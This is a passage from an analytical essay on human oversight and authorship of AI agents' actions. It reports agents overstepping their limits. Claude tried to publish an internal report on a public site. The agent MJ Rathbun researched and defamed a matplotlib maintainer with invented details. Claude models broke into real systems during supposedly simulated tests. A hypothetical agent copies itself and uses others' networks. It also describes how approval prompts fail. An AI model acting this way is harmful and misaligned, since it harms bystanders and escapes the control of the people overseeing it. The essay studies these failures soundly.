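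The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. A user who sees every command beforehand can reject it, and so has less need to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Nobody knows how many of the other 91% of turns had anyone watching. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so for most of them it hardly matters whether anyone was. But the longest turns are getting longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

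When people interrupted Claude, they most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Users changed what they wanted in only 5% of interruptions. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. A user who picks one makes a real decision about how to do the task, although Claude chose the options and when to ask.

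Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by AI agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes misclassified them as involving a human, so both figures are probably too high. People seem to be least involved in the tasks that leave the most steps unspecified.

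### Clicking yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that approving an AI agent's action makes a person its author. Users approved 97% of the prompts that Claude Code showed them. This rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

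The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because the fastest clickers would have reached 50 prompts soonest. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it was replacing the prompts with *auto mode*, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but on Anthropic's own figures, 110 of the 1,053 would have got past both the tester and the software. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading when they have to click "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

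A user who approves an agent's request without reading it makes a decision of a sort, much like someone who signs an unread contract. But a user who does this fifty times in a row has made only one decision, to let the agent act without review. They are the author of what the agent then does to about the same extent as someone who turned off the approval prompts at the start.

Users give plans more attention, and reject 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Someone who has read a plan and sent it back for changes has decided on the main steps, and on Bratman's theory they can leave the details for later. But an agent may improvise its most harmful step. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The person who wanted the report on the internal drive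 would be unlikely to see publishing it as a way of putting it there.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions on 14 August. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Users who had never picked a setting received a notice, so the decision that they would stop approving each step was largely Anthropic's. Those users still gave the agent its tasks, unlike the owner of a phone with an uninvited shopping assistant.

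### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free graph-drawing software with about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers require that any new code involve a human who understands the change. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make the software faster. Shambaugh closed it, as he routinely did with such submissions. He had also set that task aside for beginners to learn from.

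An AI agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had gone through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that probably no human had told the agent to do this. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

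MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can install. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains that it breaks a goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, and alerts its owner only if it needs passwords or payment details. At first nobody knew who the owner was. In a second post headed *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that someone might have asked for the attack, or it might have emerged from the agent's "soul" file, a plain-English description of its personality that the agent can edit. He thought the difference mattered little, because either way one person with a hundred agents could now harass thousands of people. He is right about the danger, but the difference matters a great deal for authorship, because someone who asks for an attack and gets one is its author even if the agent chooses the words.

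The operator came forward anonymously later that month. In the statement quoted in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator said the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to manage its own schedule and to blog frequently, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not asked for the attack or read it before it appeared.

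The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the agent's soul file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

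If the operator's account is true, a combative post about a rejected bug fix was well within what they had asked for. Digging into a stranger's life and inventing facts about him was further from it, and arguably forbidden by the rule against being an asshole. The operator resembles a newspaper owner who prints every letter unread. Such an owner can fairly be held responsible for publishing a libel, but did not decide to attack anyone in particular.

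The agent's operator kept it running for six days after the post appeared and has not explained why. They said that when the agent told them about negative feedback, they replied, "You should act more professional." Once they knew about the post, they were choosing to leave the agent running and its blog online, and from then on the attack was much more clearly theirs.

In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator said they could not tell which model had added or changed lines in the soul file such as "Don't stand down". The agent may therefore have written the instruction that best explains the attack. The operator had at least allowed such changes, and so had the people who wrote OpenClaw's default soul file, which includes the line "This file is yours to evolve."

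This account rests largely on the word of MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator, who has an obvious reason to deny having ordered the attack. Shambaugh believes the operator. But the operator had connected MJ Rathbun to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that much of the activity there was plainly human.

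### Break-ins that were supposed to be simulated

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate case, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

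The people running these tests asked for attacks on pretend targets, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator says they never asked for an attack at all. Like Davidson's coffee spiller, the testers authored something they did not mean to do. An actor who fires a prop gun that somebody else has loaded likewise authored the shot, though most of the blame may belong to whoever loaded it. In these tests, most of the blame may belong to whoever left the connection open or failed to check it.

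The models' own conduct does little to change this. If a human tester had noticed signs that the systems were real and carried on, the people who set the test could have called that an intervening act, but courts have not treated software as capable of one. The "as if present" rule from the spring-gun cases also counts against the people who set the test, because a person at the keyboard who saw those signs should have stopped. The false instruction probably made matters worse, because good simulations are full of realistic detail, and a model told it is in one can attribute anything that looks real to the simulation.

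Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, meaning roughly that the models did not act as their developers wanted. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to such language about another incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that investigators who focus on a model's behaviour and neglect the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made risk building the company's defence for it. Anthropic did disclose the misconfiguration along with the misbehaviour. A model can be both badly trained and badly supervised, and finding that it was badly trained does not establish who was responsible for supervising it. To name a human author, one would want to know who set up the connection, who was supposed to test it, and whether anybody was watching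 when the models got out.

### Signing for a laptop

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a buyer approves an order or a set of limits by signing a digital document, called a *mandate*, with a secret key, usually on their own device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one digit of the price would invalidate it. If the buyer signed a limit of $900, neither they nor the company behind the AI agent can later claim that it was a different amount.

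Suppose an agent finds a laptop, the shop draws up an order for that model at $880, and the buyer, who is present, signs it. This purchase is about as clearly the buyer's own as one they made by clicking. The signature may also cover more than they would like. If the agent falsely said the buyer was a student and the order lists a student discount, the buyer can hardly disown the lie after signing.

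A buyer who will be absent signs a mandate that sets the limits in advance. When Google announced the protocol in September 2025, its example was an instruction to buy concert tickets the moment they went on sale. For the laptop, the mandate might allow one purchase below $900 before the end of April. A mandate that names the exact model is a script, whereas with one that asks for "a good laptop", the buyer configures the agent and leaves the choice to it. The signature is valid in both cases, so it can prove what the buyer permitted but not that the buyer chose the laptop.

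The end date is valuable because, unlike ExxonMobil's standing voting instruction, the mandate lapses even if the buyer forgets about it. A mandate also helps the shop, which might otherwise have to argue under the UN model law about who used the system.

But people who sign often could stop checking what they sign. Someone who buys a laptop every four years will probably read the order, while someone who signs for groceries every three days may soon pay as little attention as Anthropic's testers paid to permission prompts. The protocol would still record a valid signature each time.

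### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These include many systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help officials examine asylum claims. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under the same article, they should remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

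A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border work.

This standard is much better than requiring only a person with a button. The Patriot crews would not have met it, because their training had not prepared them for false alarms. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of decisions per person. Knowing about automation bias is also unlikely to keep anyone alert through the fiftieth prompt of the day.

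Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but does not generally require a person to approve each step. This may allow a company to rely on monitoring and a way to intervene. Anthropic argued in its February study that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later experiment supports this, though Anthropic also benefits when its agents run longer without stopping.

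These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Even then, they are unlikely to cover an agent that buys a laptop or one that fixes bugs and writes a blog, because neither use is on the high-risk list. Raji and Bashir found in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) that neither the EU nor the United States had a governance framework specifically for AI agents. The only one they knew of was Singapore's, from January 2026.

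### Whose agent was it?

An overseer can be responsible for an AI agent only if somebody can tell which agent acted and for whom. MJ Rathbun was a single agent with a single operator, yet people learned about that operator only through a voluntary confession. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case set in 2030. An AI model offers to speed up someone's home internet, and the owner taps "Yes". The model makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies and an outside mapping service. The owner declines to look at the technical details. Three months later, the FBI tells the owner that the house has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the change.

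Arbel and colleagues call tying each action to a human principal *thin* identification, and compare it to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Thin identification is difficult because AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and because a single job can pass through several companies' systems. If investigators cannot tell the agents apart, they may attribute one agent's action to another agent's principal.

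Even perfect tracing might lead only to the homeowner, who wanted faster internet. They would not have recognised using a defence contractor's network as a way to get it, so tracing the intrusion to them would not make them its author. They would have been its author if they had opened the technical details, read about the neighbours' networks and tapped "Yes" again. Not reading the details seems to have protected them, which is a problem for any rule that rewards people for supervising their agents.

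Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding humans accountable will be enough, because people cannot fully control agents that work unsupervised for long periods. They want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly. To do so, the law would need *thick* identification, which means sorting agents into lasting units with coherent goals. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued, and its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. They predict that AI systems that needed the corporation's money and computing power would be careful to share control only with systems that had the same goals.

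The certificate would work well for purchases, because a shop can refuse an order that lacks one. It would do much less against an attack like the one on Shambaugh, because people read anonymous blog posts without asking for a certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would be insufficient, but an operator who rotates models to avoid detection is also unlikely to obey a mandate. The prediction about careful AI systems also assumes that their goals stay fairly stable. MJ Rathbun ran on several models and had a personality file that changed without its operator noticing how. The human owners of an algorithmic corporation might, like Morrisons, have to answer for something they had not done.

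### What the records leave out

*Incident 1373* covers the Shambaugh case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The entry identifies neither the operator nor the underlying model, and lists MJ Rathbun as one of its own deployers. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it cannot show how often AI agents do this sort of thing. Shambaugh knew what OpenClaw was and had a blog, but a victim without that knowledge or a blog might have concluded that some stranger disliked them.

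Anthropic's figures come from a large body of ordinary use, but they cover only its own models and mostly the writing of software, which people can test before they rely on it. When other companies build agents on those models, Anthropic sees individual actions but cannot reliably link the actions that belong to one job. It cannot always tell a real financial trade from a test, or see whether someone checked the result later.

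Logs do not record whether the person who clicked to approve a command had read it. Anthropic could find out only by planting a command that no careful reader would approve. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A company that relies on its staff to approve what AI agents do could run the same kind of test to learn roughly how reliable their approvals are.
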